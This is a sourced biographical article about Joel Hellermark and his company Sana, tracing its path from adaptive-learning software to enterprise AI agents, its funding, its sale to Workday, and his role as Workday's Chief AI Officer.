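# Joel Hellermark: the Swedish founder of Sana and Chief AI Officer of Workday

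## How Hellermark learned to program and came to found Sana

Joel Hellermark is a Swedish programmer and entrepreneur who founded the artificial intelligence (AI) company Sana, first called Sana Labs, in Stockholm in 2016. He is now Chief AI Officer of Workday, a US company that sells personnel, payroll and finance software to large organisations. Workday bought Sana for about $1.1 billion. The deal was announced in September 2025 and closed that November, according to *Svenska AI-raketen Sana kopplas till Claude och Copilot* (Colliander, 2026). Sana's products train employees, search a company's information and carry out office tasks, and Workday is now making Sana the starting page for its own software. For example, Sana can handle a request for leave or a new password without involving a person, and it can check a recruiter's open positions before the recruiter logs in, according to *Workday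 makes Sana its new home for AI-driven HR and finance* (Dotson, 2026).

Hellermark started in machine learning, in which a program works out its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. A large language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions and write. Sana builds on models made by other companies. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, including actions in other programs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. In 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released, machine learning was the only one of these that mattered to Sana's business.

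### Stanford courses at 13, an internship at 14

Most public information about Hellermark's teenage years comes from short speaker biographies published by conferences. According to WISE's *Joel Hellermark*, from an education summit in Qatar, he taught himself to code in C at 13 and founded his first company at 16. C is an unusual first language for a child because it is old and rather unforgiving, and the programmer must manage the computer's memory by hand. Slush's *Joel Hellermark*, from a start-up conference in Helsinki, gives the same facts in the same words, including the phrase "an enterprising child", which also appears in IVA's *Från lokal succé till global spelare* (2024), from a Swedish event. These are copies of one text, which presumably came from Hellermark or his company, so the repetition doesn't make the account more reliable.

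Hellermark learned to program from courses that Stanford University had put online for free. According to Workday's article about its purchase of Sana, he stumbled on them at 13 and founded Sana at 19, which puts the courses around 2010. Billing (2024), in *Can Sana's AI really reason?*, an interview for the start-up news site Sifted, writes that he took the Stanford classes "instead of going to university". This conflates two things that happened about six years apart, since at 13 he was not choosing between a web course and a degree. Sifted is independent of the company, but Billing probably also relied on Hellermark for this point. Buteau, in *Lessons from Joel Hellermark*, a digest of Hellermark's interviews, traces the Stanford detail to what he told the magazine Scandinavian MIND, and adds that he then used his new skills at a digital agency.

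Stokel-Walker's *Using machine learning to improve human learning* also supports the account of the agency, quoting Ted Persson: "When he was 14 years old, he did an internship at my agency." Persson kept an eye on him from then on, and calls him a "wunderkind" with both technical ability and social skill.

Persson later became a partner at EQT Ventures, a venture capital fund, and the article ran on the fund's own site. According to Malmberg, in *Sana’s AI-Fueled Journey to a $1.1bn Exit*, the fund invested in Sana in early 2021. An investor has reason to praise a founder he backed, so "wunderkind" carries less weight coming from Persson. The internship is the best-supported fact about Hellermark's life before Sana, because Persson knew about it first-hand and had little reason to invent a 14-year-old's work placement.

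The evidence for Hellermark's video company is thin. WISE and Slush call it "a video recommendation technology", and IVA calls it a "video recommendation engine". Nordic Business Forum's *Joel Hellermark*, an entry in a list of northern Europeans aged 25 and under, describes it as a business built on an application for video recommendations. The Deep View's *Sana's mission to solve humanity's greatest meta-problem*, a newsletter issue that Sana sponsored, describes it as an algorithm. None of these accounts names the company, mentions a customer or explains what became of it. It may have been a registered business with users, or a school-age project that was later called a company. Billing notes that Swedes have often described Hellermark as something of a child genius. That reputation depends heavily on how young he was when he did things, and of his early achievements, the video company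 has the least evidence behind it.

### From recommending videos to recommending lessons

What the company worked on is still worth understanding, because Sana's first products used the same idea.

A recommendation engine predicts how much a person will like something they haven't tried. For videos, the data can be arranged in a table with a row for each viewer and a column for each video. A cell holds a score, such as the share of the video that the viewer watched. Almost all the cells are empty, because nobody has time to watch more than a small part of the catalogue, and the engine estimates the missing scores.

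One standard technique, matrix factorisation, gives each viewer a short list of numbers and each video a list of the same length. To predict a score, the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Take a viewer with the numbers (0.9, 0.1) and a video with (1.0, 0.2). The prediction is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, so this viewer will probably watch nearly all of it. For a video with (0.1, 0.9) the same sum comes to 0.18, and the engine leaves that one out. The numbers start out random. The program compares its predictions with the cells it does have, shifts every number slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody tells it that the first number stands for a taste for comedy, or that there is such a thing as comedy. (This is the textbook version. Hellermark's biographies do not describe the method he used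 at 16.)

A similar table can have students in the rows and exercises in the columns, with each cell recording whether the answer was right. It is just as empty, and the same procedure predicts how a student would do on an exercise she has never seen, using the records of students who made similar mistakes. If students who struggle with fractions nearly always fail at percentages too, the program can send a student back to fractions first. The case for using software is that a teacher with thirty students cannot do this for each of them, as a private tutor does all the time.

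Teaching is harder than recommending videos, though. A viewer's taste changes slowly, while a student who is learning changes from one exercise to the next, so the order of the answers matters, and a plain table doesn't record it. A video service can show whatever has the highest predicted score, but a teaching program that did this would choose exercises the student can already do. It has to choose the exercise that will help the student do better on others. That gain is hard to measure because it shows up later and the student might have made it anyway.

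Descriptions of Sana's early work closely match this picture. According to WISE, Sana's algorithms recommended lessons in real time from each student's learning patterns. They used deep neural networks, which are programs that learn from data by adjusting the links between simple numerical units arranged in many layers. Sana engineer Viktor Qvafordt calls the core product "a recommender system for personalized learning" in *Viktor creates products that bring the benefit of AI to education*, a profile by KTH, the Stockholm university he graduated from. The product plugged into other companies' online learning platforms. Because Qvafordt was working on it, he is a better source on its design than a conference page.

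Hellermark may have had the idea for Sana before the video company. Stokel-Walker dates Hellermark's first thoughts about machine learning and education to the internship, two years earlier, though the article's chronology may be loose. Either way, by the time Hellermark left school, he had encountered the technique in an easy setting and wanted to try it in a difficult one.

He also had large hopes for it. Buteau reports that in a 2017 TEDx talk in Stockholm, Hellermark complained that schools still give identical material to students with different needs. He then took a reported one-year learning advantage and imagined it compounding over twelve years into a hundredfold gain, a figure Buteau labels hypothetical. That would require growth of about 47 percent a year, with each year's gain multiplying all the earlier ones. Students who simply learned 47 percent more than their peers every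 year would end up with only 1.47 times as much learning.

### A company instead of a degree

Hellermark started Sana straight after finishing school in 2016, according to Billing, and did not go to university. He may have started it slightly before he finished, since Zonebourse, a market-data site, lists his term as chief executive as beginning on 27 April 2016, some weeks before Swedish schools break up in June. According to Nordic Business Forum, he wrote an early version of Sana's algorithm during his last year at school.

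The timing favored starting Sana at once, because several years at university would have meant missing much of a change in AI. Anton Osika, Sana's first employee and later the founder of the app-building company Lovable, discusses the period in *Anton Osika*, an episode of Sana's podcast hosted by Hellermark. AI had traditionally meant expert systems, which follow rules that specialists write, but deep learning had started to work in certain areas. Osika recalls an "AlphaGo moment", referring to the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

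Hellermark had skipped a degree and lacked research training, so the company depended on people he hired who had it. Osika had taken far more courses in physics and computer science than his degree required, and had also studied neuroscience. Qvafordt finished a master's programme in mathematics in 2016. Osika remembers the early days as largely research, "modeling student learning with neural networks".

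Stokel-Walker writes that Hellermark spent a summer reading books on neuroscience in collaboration with a researcher at Cambridge University, to find out how people learn "on a molecular level". Stokel-Walker doesn't give the year, name the researcher or link any particular finding to Sana's algorithms. A direct link seems unlikely, because knowing what happens between two nerve cells does little to help decide whether a pupil should do fractions or percentages next, and a recommender of the kind Sana built needs records of answers, not a theory of the brain. Hellermark seems to have reached a similar view. According to Buteau's summary of a 2018 interview with the magazine 52 Insights, he cautioned that neuroscience explains only part of how people learn, and he favoured networks that learn from data over rules coded by hand.

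The summer probably mattered more for the question it left him with. Hellermark told Stokel-Walker that Sana was "very much founded around" the idea that machine learning could enhance human learning, though the business idea had evolved since. In The Deep View he said that Sana "wasn't really founded on a business idea". He wanted a place like Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory where the transistor was invented. Scientists, designers, engineers and marketers would work there on tools for learning. He also borrowed the designer Buckminster Fuller's notion of a "meta-problem", a problem whose solution helps to solve all the others, and considered access to knowledge the biggest of them. He described Sana as his life's work, something he could spend decades on.

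These are Hellermark's own recollections, published in an issue his company paid for, and he presents the lack of a business plan as a strength. But they agree with the older material that the main focus was learning. According to Workday's article, the belief behind Sana was instead that people would one day converse with information rather than search for it, and its mission from 2016 was to transform access to knowledge. That is a good description of what Workday was buying in 2025, but a poor one of the company that WISE and Qvafordt describe, which recommended exercises to students. The earlier descriptions are more trustworthy here because their writers didn't know what Sana would later sell.

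### The first money

Sana raised $1 million in seed funding in 2017, according to Nordic Business Forum. Seed funding is the first substantial outside money a start-up takes, usually in exchange for shares and often before it has much to sell. The sum is plausible but thinly supported, since the entry names no investors and cites no document. Stokel-Walker writes that Sana spent its first couple of years on research and development and launched its learning product for businesses in 2019.

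Hellermark knew few investors, so he listed the people he most wanted as backers, found their contact details online and approached them cold by phone or email. The list included Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Tim Cook of Apple and the musician Kanye West. "I didn't have a big network, and was trying to hack the ..." he told Stokel-Walker, who does not report that any of the three replied.

These calls and emails may date from several years after the founding rather than from the 2017 round, because Stokel-Walker tells the story alongside EQT Ventures' interest in Sana, and EQT did not invest until 2021. In that account, the investor that did back Sana was Persson's fund, and Persson had known Hellermark since he was 14.

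## How Sana moved from personalised teaching to an AI assistant for companies

For its first three years, Sana sold software to companies that already taught people online, and offered no courses of its own. By 2025 it was selling AI agents to large employers. Hellermark had changed Sana's customers as well as its product, selling first to education companies, then to personnel departments, then to whole offices, and finally to the executives who decide which AI systems a company runs.

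### An engine for education companies

The early clients had lessons and students but presumably few machine learning engineers. They connected to Sana through an API, which lets programs exchange data. A client's platform sent a student's answers and response times, and Sana's software returned the exercise the student should do next. In an article that WISE published, Sana told language-learning companies that they could have this ready in "days, not months". In Content Engine's *Sana Labs and Six Red Marbles Announce Partnership for Personalized Learning Solutions*, Hellermark described Sana's technology as the seventh service, added to the six that Six Red Marbles, a producer of course material, offered its clients.

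In its description for Reimagine Education, an awards competition, Sana said the engine had two parts. A "prediction network" estimated how a student would respond to a piece of content. A "planning network" then picked the content that would most raise skill and engagement over time.

Sana's prediction methods did very well in a public contest that the language app Duolingo ran in 2018. Contestants received the exercises that learners of English, Spanish and French had done in their first 30 days, and had to predict which words each learner would get wrong in roughly the last tenth of those exercises. In *Second Language Acquisition Modeling*, Osika, Nilsson and colleagues (2018) explain that Sana averaged the predictions of two models. One was a recurrent neural network that read the answers in order and updated its representation of the learner as it went. The other consisted of thousands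 of decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier trees, and used data such as how often and how recently the learner had practised a word.

The main score, AUC, is how often the model rates a randomly chosen word the learner got wrong as riskier than a randomly chosen word the learner got right, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the English data the network scored 0.851, the trees 0.856 and the average of the two 0.861. The differences are small, but neither model would have won alone, and the average came first in all three languages. *Multi-task Learning for Low-resource Second Language Acquisition Modeling* (2019), a paper by outside researchers, treats Sana's method as the best so far on the contest data and then improves on it slightly.

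Osika and colleagues acknowledged that the contest was far from real use. The data included information about the future that a live product would not have. Every learner in the test had also appeared in the training data, and the trees relied so heavily on the learner's identity that they would have done worse with a new student.

The contest also tested only the prediction of mistakes, not whether students learn more when software picks their exercises, which is what Sana's clients were paying for. As evidence of better learning, Sana's entry at Reimagine Education cites a gain of two standard deviations from personalised education, enough to lift an average student above about 98 percent of a class. That figure is well known from Benjamin Bloom's 1984 work on pupils with human tutors, and is little evidence of how well Sana's software works. The entry's figure of 70 million students counts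 everyone on the clients' platforms, whether or not Sana ever recommended anything to them.

According to Lunden's (2022) TechCrunch article, *Sana raises $34M for its AI-based knowledge management and learning platform*, Hellermark had two main reasons for leaving this market. Customers kept asking for a front end, the part that people see and use, so Sana built one. Schools were also hard to serve at scale because a product must adapt to each country. "From day one we wanted to be a large company," he told Lunden, which fits a little awkwardly with his later remark that Sana wasn't really founded on a business idea. But his reasoning about schools is sound, because a mathematics course for twelve-year-olds has to follow the local curriculum, while a bank can give the same course on data analysis to its staff in Stockholm and New York.

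### Courses for employees

Sana's new customers were the personnel departments of large companies, which usually run a learning management system, software that assigns courses to employees and records who finished them. According to Stokel-Walker, Hellermark complained that these systems put administration and legal compliance first and the learner last. *Our Investment in Sana Labs* (Chopin, Pappas and Sandell, 2023), written by investors at the venture capital firm NEA, makes the related point that a course often stays unchanged in such a system for years while the company changes.

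The launch date depends on what counts as the product. Stokel-Walker puts it in 2019, but in Sana's May 2023 letter *Reaching $62m in Series B*, Hellermark dates the learning management system to "two years ago". Most likely Sana started with adaptive courses in 2019 and had a full replacement for the older systems by 2021. VentureBeat's *Sana Labs raises $18 million to upskill workers remotely using machine learning* reports that by January 2021 customers could already upload material and design courses in Sana's own authoring tool.

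Sana used the same teaching method as the earlier engine. During the pandemic, it offered hospitals a course on treating and preventing COVID-19. The software tested what each nurse knew and built a programme to fill the gaps, so a nurse who already understood infection control could skip that material. It also sent small prompts, or "nudges", to people who seemed likely to drop out.

Sana told VentureBeat that 2,000 hospitals had used the platform to train more than 80,000 health workers. That averages about 40 people per hospital, so most hospitals probably used it in a few wards rather than for their whole staff. In Sana's December 2022 letter, *Announcing our Series B round*, Hellermark put the number at 100,000 and called them all nurses. Both figures come from the company, and neither measures how much the workers learned.

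Sana was lucky to have a product ready in 2020, when employers had to move training online. Its customers in early 2021 included Novartis, Amgen, PepsiCo and the New York hospital group Mount Sinai, and Stokel-Walker adds Merck, Klarna and Spotify. That year Sana introduced Sana Live, which let colleagues take a course together over video. The platform developed into what the company now sells as Sana Learn.

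### From courses to search

To write a course about a company's products, software must read the company's documents. Once it can do that, employees may be able to get answers from it without taking the course. Sana released tools for both purposes in 2022. Sana Assistant generated course material, and Universal Search answered questions in ordinary language. The platform connected to programs such as Slack, Salesforce and Notion, according to *Building the Organizational Knowledge Graph* (2022), a post by Menlo Ventures, which led Sana's next funding round.

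Search also solved a commercial problem. Most people open a training platform only when someone assigns them a course, but Hellermark told Lunden that people were using Sana daily and weekly.

Hellermark's letters suggest that the move to an AI assistant was less planned than later accounts make it sound. Malmberg writes that the first product was by design a launchpad for AI agents, and Hellermark told Workday that Sana started as "sort of a 'Google for your company'". But in December 2022, a couple of weeks after ChatGPT appeared, he promised to "double down on our core learning platform" and to "continue exploring" search. By May 2023 he was calling Sana AI, an assistant connected to all of a company's applications, the next chapter in Sana's story, and describing the previous six months of progress in AI as astounding. He seems to have seen that a side project had become the main opportunity,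 and he changed focus within months.

Sana could move that fast because it was already working with language models. Hellermark told Lunden that Sana had used OpenAI's models "from day one". That can't mean since 2016, because OpenAI did not sell access to its language models until 2020, and Sana's 2018 contest entry used models Sana had trained itself. But having a working product in December 2022 supports the claim that Sana started this work before ChatGPT's release.

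Lunden also asked what happens when two documents contradict each other. Hellermark said customers could mark sources as verified, rank them, and block employees from seeing unverified ones. She called this "not a fully satisfactory answer", and it does leave customers with the hardest part, deciding which sources to trust.

### How the 2024 assistant answered a question

By spring 2024, a simple search had become a procedure with several steps, which Hellermark called "step reasoning" when he launched a version named A-4 that May. *The Bitter Lessons* (Hellermark, 2024), an essay on building the assistant, shows why the steps were necessary with a request to list all companies with more than $5 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR) that "we've met in Europe over the last 12 months". ARR is the yearly value of the subscriptions a company has sold.

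The usual tool at the time was vector search. A program turns each passage of text into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. This works well for "what is our policy on parental leave?" but badly here, because "more than $5 million" is a condition to check and has little to do with similar meaning. A note about a $3 million company in Paris gets a list very similar to that of a note about an $8 million company in Berlin.

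Suppose a sales manager makes the request, and her colleagues have met three firms in the past year: Alfa ($8 million, in Berlin), Beta ($12 million, in Boston) and Gamma ($3 million, in Paris). The firms are invented, but the steps follow the order Hellermark described to Billing.

1. Before anyone asks anything, Sana indexes the company's systems, including sales records, documents and meeting transcripts. It copies each employee's access rights as well, so the manager can't get an answer out of a file she isn't allowed to open.
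2. The assistant writes a plan. It needs the revenue of each firm, the place and date of each meeting, and a way to combine them.
3. It searches the systems named in the plan. The sales database has the revenues, and the meeting records have the places and dates.
4. It gathers the results into one structure. Here it uses a knowledge graph, which stores things and the links between them, such as "Alfa, met in, Berlin". Filtering for Europe removes Beta, and filtering for revenue removes Gamma.
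5. It passes the question and the remaining facts to a language model, which writes the reply: one company, Alfa, with $8 million in revenue.

The language model doesn't need stored knowledge of Alfa because it only has to put the results of the earlier steps into words. This makes it less likely to produce a made-up answer, but a mistake in the index or the plan will still reach the reader in fluent prose. Sana partly addressed this by showing users the steps and sources and letting them make corrections.

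Billing asked in a headline whether Sana's AI could really reason, and Hellermark said yes. The methods he names in the essay are well known, such as chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A sales manager would find it more useful to know how often the list is right. The closest figure Hellermark gives is that the assistant could handle 80 percent of queries well, and he does not explain how he measured it.

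### What Hellermark found difficult

The essay takes its title from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods using more computing power have repeatedly outperformed methods that depend on human cleverness. It is Hellermark's fullest account of what went wrong, though it is also partly an advertisement and ends with an invitation to try the product.

Vector search disappointed Sana. Company documents also went out of date quickly, so Sana had to keep re-indexing them and build ways for people to verify or retire a page. Every team wanted its own assistant, but fine-tuning a model for each (training it further on that team's examples) was too hard for customers without AI specialists, so Sana let them set up assistants through menus. Hellermark calls the work of matching access rights across more than 100 programs "a massive undertaking". The remaining 20 percent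 of queries covered a huge range of odd cases, many involving slides, images and tables.

Sutton's lesson applies to only part of this list. A better model from OpenAI or Anthropic would improve the assistant's planning with little effort from Sana, much as Sutton would predict. But the model alone could not determine which of two price lists is current, or which files a trainee may read. Sana had to solve those problems through sustained engineering, and a customer couldn't solve them just by buying access to a model.

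### Other companies' models

In 2022 Hellermark told Lunden that companies like OpenAI would supply the underlying models while Sana focused on "the user experience on top of this". He stressed a "deep partnership" with OpenAI at the time. But in April 2024 he wrote that committing to a single provider felt risky, and a month later Sana's customers could choose among GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Mistral, or let Sana pick a model for the task.

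This suited Sana, which had raised about $85 million by then, far too little to compete with the leading laboratories at training models. Whenever one of them released a better model, Sana could add it to the list, but so could its rivals. Goldman (2024), in *AI startup Glean aiming to build the ‘Google for Work’*, reports that Glean, an American competitor with nearly the same slogan as Hellermark's, raised $260 million that September at a valuation of $4.6 billion. That was about twice Sana's total funding, even including the round Sana raised a month later.

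The model makers were a bigger threat because they could build the front end themselves. In *Workday Acquires Sana To Transform Its Learning Platform And Much More*, the personnel-software analyst Josh Bersin lists Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the competitors. His *Workday and Sana Unveil A Bold New Strategy For AI* adds that most companies had already chosen OpenAI, Anthropic or Gemini, and that after spending money on those, they could find another front end hard to justify. Bersin's doubts deserve more weight than his praise, because he is a partner of Sana, admires the product and runs his own firm's assistant on it.

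In his interview with Billing, Hellermark answered that Sana had spent eight years learning to index companies' systems and would own the best index and the best user experience. Eight years overstates it, because Sana spent the first three recommending exercises to students. The index was an advantage, but a richer competitor could copy it.

### Sana Agents

An assistant that finds answers still leaves employees to act on them. In October 2024 Sana announced tools that let customers build their own AI agents without writing code. Hellermark's examples were agents that fill in a customer's request for proposals or update a sales record in Salesforce from call notes. Workday (2025) similarly describes Sana Agents as a builder for agents that draw on a company's data and automate repetitive work. The name probably came later than the product, since the essay's own page is subtitled "Building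 Sana AI", while Sana now lists the essay elsewhere on its site as "Building Sana Agents".

To speed this up, Sana bought CTRL, an Israeli start-up that automated multi-step office work and had raised $9 million. According to CTech's *AI startup Sana buys Israel’s Ctrl to drive automated workflow*, the companies did not disclose the price. Sana's target customers also changed again. Malmberg writes that it was now selling to chief information officers and company leaders, who control larger budgets than training departments but also get pitches from Microsoft and Google.

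The evidence that the agents and assistants saved time is mostly promotional. In its October 2024 announcement, Sana claimed time savings of 95 percent in finding product information and productivity gains of up to 90 percent at unnamed industrial companies. The only customer to give a figure under his own name, Peter Jidesjö of the wheelchair maker Permobil, reported much more believable savings of 15 to 20 percent on some technical support cases.

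### Funding and customers

Sana raised money six times before the sale. Punshi's *EQT Ventures leads $18m round for Sana Labs* (2021) lists the first three rounds. Techarenan's *Sana Labs raises $34m to expand workplace-focused, AI-powered learning platform* (2022) matches Lunden's account of the fourth. AIwire published the company's announcement of the fifth round, which Sana treated as an extension of the fourth, in *Sana Raises Additional $28M to Build Universal AI Platform for the Enterprise* (2023). *Forbes* reported the same amount in *This 26-Year-Old Has Raised Another $28 Million To Build An AI Assistant*. Sana's law firm, DLA Piper, confirms the sixth round.

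| Date announced | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1 million | unknown | unknown | Punshi |
| 2018 | $4 million | unknown | unknown | Punshi |
| January 2021 | $18 million | EQT Ventures | unknown | Punshi |
| December 2022 | $34 million | Menlo Ventures | $180 million | Lunden; Techarenan |
| May 2023 | $28 million | NEA | $250 million | AIwire; Billing for the valuation |
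| October 2024 | $55 million | NEA | $500 million | Sana; DLA Piper |

The amounts add up to $140 million, consistent with the total of "over $130M" in FinSMEs' *Sana Raises $55M in Funding* (2024). Menlo Ventures dates the EQT round to late 2020, probably because the parties signed before they announced it. The $180 million valuation is post-money, meaning it includes the new cash, so that round's investors got about 19 percent of the company for their $34 million. Billing is the only source for the $250 million figure. Workday's venture fund joined the May 2023 round, making Workday a shareholder more than two years before it bought Sana.

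A DLA Piper notice about EQT's investment names Anna Nordell as a founder alongside Hellermark. Techarenan also calls Hellermark a co-founder, though most accounts mention only him.

Sana had 50 employees in January 2021 and over 100 in May 2024. Hellermark put the number at 150 that October, in *Sana reaches $130M in total funding*. The company had about 100 business customers in December 2022 and about 300 in May 2024. By then, about 20,000 other commercial users had signed up through its website. The issue of The Deep View that Sana paid for gives a figure of 15,000 companies for 2024. That figure probably includes small firms that signed up online, so 300 is the better guide to how many large organisations were paying.

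The growth rates all come from Sana or its investors. Stokel-Walker, writing for EQT Ventures, reports that annual recurring revenue was growing by an average of 27 percent a month, or almost eighteenfold if sustained for a year. Techarenan reports a sevenfold rise in the year to December 2022, and Hellermark told Billing in May 2024 that Sana was growing fourfold a year. Growth normally slows like this as a company gets bigger. None of these sources gives revenue in dollars, and a fourfold rise from $20 million is a much bigger achievement than one from $1 million.

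User numbers are even harder to interpret. Sana made its assistant free in April 2024 and counted 100,000 new workspaces within six months, but a workspace may be one person who tried it once. That October, Hellermark wrote that Sana had gone from zero to a million users. Malmberg still gave the figure as "more than one million" after the sale agreement in September 2025, so either growth had slowed or the figure was out of date.

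## The sale to Workday and his present role

On 16 September 2025, eleven months after Sana's $55 million funding round, Workday (2025) announced that it would acquire all of Sana's shares for about $1.1 billion. It completed the purchase on 4 November. According to Colliander, the sellers included EQT, the billionaire Katarina Martinson, and Sven Hagströmer, founder of the Swedish online broker Avanza.

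The main reason Hellermark gave for selling was to reach more people. Sana's products had served just over a million people in nine years, while Workday had 75 million users. In *A note from Joel Hellermark, founder and CEO, Sana*, he told partners and investors that Sana could reach its goal "substantially faster" with Workday, and that he would keep leading the team. He did not mention competition, but the sale eased that problem too, because Workday could offer Sana to people whose employers were already paying for Workday. The 75 million is an upper limit, though, since many of those people probably open Workday only to book leave or look at a payslip.

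Workday wanted a "new front door for work", one place where employees would search for information, start tasks and take courses. It would use files from Google Drive and SharePoint as well as Workday's own data. Sana Learn would also add AI-made courses and tutoring to Workday Learning, Workday's older training product. As evidence that Sana worked, Workday repeated the percentages Sana had published in October 2024, still without naming the customers.

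Workday's chief executive at the time, Carl Eschenbach, called the deal "transformational" in UNLEASH's *Workday CEO Carl Eschenbach announces ‘transformational’ acquisition of Sana* (2025). The personnel-software commentator Thomas Otter disagreed in *Bigger company buys smaller company, again*. He considered it a prudent purchase that filled some gaps in Workday's products and used a small part of its cash. Otter was right about the money, but the deal did more than fill gaps, since Workday went on to rebuild its whole interface around Sana.

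### What the price shows

Workday paid about 4.4 times Sana's May 2023 valuation of $250 million, a good result for 28 months. Investors from the May 2023 round made less than 4.4 times their money because Sana issued new shares in October 2024, which reduced existing shareholders' percentage of the company. If the $500 million valuation in the October round included the $55 million of new cash, earlier shareholders kept 89 percent of the company, and a stake bought in May 2023 grew about 3.9 times.

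The sale price was about 2.2 times the October 2024 valuation, which is the better benchmark because it is more recent. Colliander, citing the business magazine *Affärsvärlden*, likewise writes that the deal doubled Sana's value from 5.2 billion kronor, then roughly $500 million. Neither multiple shows whether Workday got a bargain, because that depends on Sana's revenue, which neither company disclosed. Otter thought Workday had not overpaid but admitted he was guessing. The Josh Bersin Company's *The Reinvention of Workday*, an analyst's article from spring 2026, goes further, suggesting that Sana and Paradox, a recruiting software company that Workday also bought, could together be worth $10 billion on the open market. Its comparison is with Glean, by then valued at $7.2 billion, and it also leaves out revenue.

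The $1.1 billion price is also about one percent of the $100 billion that Hellermark mentioned to Billing in May 2024, when he said that Scott Sandell, the NEA investor on Sana's board, would not "waste time on a company that cannot grow beyond a value of $100bn". Hellermark was describing Sandell's standards and gave no date by which Sana would reach that value, so the sale didn't contradict a forecast, but it ended Sana's attempt to get there as an independent company. He had also told Billing that Sana was in a position to become a "generational company" like the ones Sandell had backed, which included Salesforce and Databricks, and those two grew very large on their own. Sana did reach the $1 billion valuation that Hellermark had hoped in the same interview it might soon have.

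### From Sana's chief executive to Chief AI Officer

In his note about the sale, Hellermark wrote that he couldn't wait to learn from Eschenbach. Hellermark had been at Workday for three months when Eschenbach stepped down as chief executive in February 2026. Aneel Bhusri, who co-founded Workday in 2005 and had led it for 15 years, returned to the role.

Bhusri returned to a company under pressure. *Inside Workday CEO Aneel Bhusri's second act* (Nusca, 2026) describes a fear among investors known as the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), or software rented over the internet. Workday has traditionally charged customers for each of their employees. If AI agents do the work of some of those employees, the customer needs fewer licences, and if AI can write a replacement for Workday, the customer may need none. Workday's shares swung between $112 and $300, and the activist investor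 Elliott Management held a $2 billion stake. Workday's chief technology officer, Peter Bailis, left that spring after about a year to join the AI company Anthropic (PYMNTS, *Workday CTO Leaves for Anthropic as AI Tools Pressure Enterprise Software*).

Bhusri's answer to the fear is that payroll has to be right every time, whereas a language model works with probabilities. This is a strong argument, since a system that got 99.9 percent of salaries right would still pay about 21 of Workday's own 20,834 employees the wrong amount each month. But it applies only to the part of Workday that calculates and records. Employees could do everything else through another company's assistant without seeing Workday. Workday therefore needed its own interface that people would choose to use, and Hellermark's team had one.

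Hellermark gained influence at Workday after the chief executive who bought Sana left. He was still chief executive of Sana when the purchase closed, and by March 2026 he was also Workday's senior vice president and general manager of AI, according to ITPro's *‘I hope there's a world where AI is complementary to humans’*. Bhusri had put general managers in charge of product areas and made them responsible for revenue and customer support as well as the product. Hellermark ran all the learning products, including Workday Learning, and the AI layer that Workday's other products would use. He reported to Gerrit Kazmaier, the president for product and technology, according to The Josh Bersin Company.

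On the earnings call of 21 May 2026, during the week of the Sana AI Summit in New York, Bhusri told investors that Workday had named Hellermark Chief AI Officer "just today" (Workday, *First Quarter Fiscal 2027 Prepared Remarks*, 2026). He explained that founders of acquired companies know how a start-up works and were helping Workday move faster. He listed no new duties, so the title may mostly have recognised a job that Hellermark was already doing.

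### What his team has shipped

When it completed the purchase, Workday promised a new interface in 2026. It arrived on 17 March, when the company launched three products (Workday, 2026). Sana for Workday lets people use Workday by typing requests instead of going through its menus. The Sana Self-Service Agent handles routine personnel and finance tasks, such as checking a payslip or changing a shift. Sana Enterprise, which costs extra, extends the same assistant to other companies' programs, including Salesforce, Slack and Gmail.

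Hellermark demonstrated them himself. He began by updating a Salesforce record from a call, an example he had used in 2024, and now accepted the update with one click. He then asked for an expense report, and Sana collected his flight tickets, hotel bill and a team dinner from his inbox. He told ITPro that Sana differed from older search products mainly because its connectors could write to other programs as well as read from them.

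The products took longer to reach customers. Josh Bersin wrote in March that all Workday customers had access to Sana for Workday "effective immediately". But in May, Kazmaier told investors that HR and finance customers who had accepted Workday's AI terms would get both it and the Self-Service Agent at the end of that month, as part of their existing contracts. He described a "super fast take off" for the Self-Service Agent, but the first Fortune 500 customers had not yet gone live.

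In May, Workday announced Sana Travel Agent, which books trips, checks them against company policy and files the expenses. It also announced Sana for ITSM (IT service management), which handles employees' requests for equipment, accounts and access. Sana for ITSM uses Workday's personnel data, since many such requests begin with a personnel change. When someone joins a company, Workday already has the start date, team and manager, so an agent can request the right accounts without asking anyone. This is much easier than the task Hellermark described in his 2024 essay, where Sana had to find facts in scattered documents that went out of date.

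Workday has also kept Sana open to models from several companies. On 28 May it announced that Google's Gemini would become Sana's default model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday, Google Expand Partnership for HR & Finance Agentic AI* (2026). In October it announced a link to Anthropic's Claude and, on the same day, made Sana the new home page for Workday. Dotson reports that this page can build a form, a calendar or an approval card in response to a request.

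The link to Claude works in both directions. A finance manager working in Claude can use Sana's agents to compare a suspicious invoice with the purchase order, and then approve it. Sana can also run a long process, such as a yearly salary review, and use Claude for a single step, like writing the explanation for one employee's raise. Workday says Claude gets only the information that step requires. In October the link was open only to customers with early access, and Workday expected a wider release towards the end of 2026.

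### How a request passes through Workday's rules

When a warehouse manager asks Sana to raise Maria's salary by 6 percent, the language model interprets the request, but the manager's own access rights determine whether it is allowed. Sana's earlier assistant also applied users' access rights to searches, and they now cover changes too. If the manager is allowed to propose a raise, the agent fills in the change. If she is working in Claude, she must confirm it before anything happens.

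Even after she confirms, Workday sends the agent's action through the employer's existing approval rules. If raises above 5 percent need a finance director's consent, this one waits for the director, just as it would if the manager had filled in the form by hand. Workday also gives each agent its own identity, with limits on what it may do and a log of what it did. By spring 2026, more than 1,200 customers were registering or monitoring agents in this way, according to The Josh Bersin Company. In November, Workday completed its purchase of C1.ai, a company that manages access rights for people and agents. Whiting (2026) reports in *Workday Launches AI Agent Deluge, Acquires Agentic Identity Startup* that Kazmaier presented C1.ai as a way to secure agents at scale.

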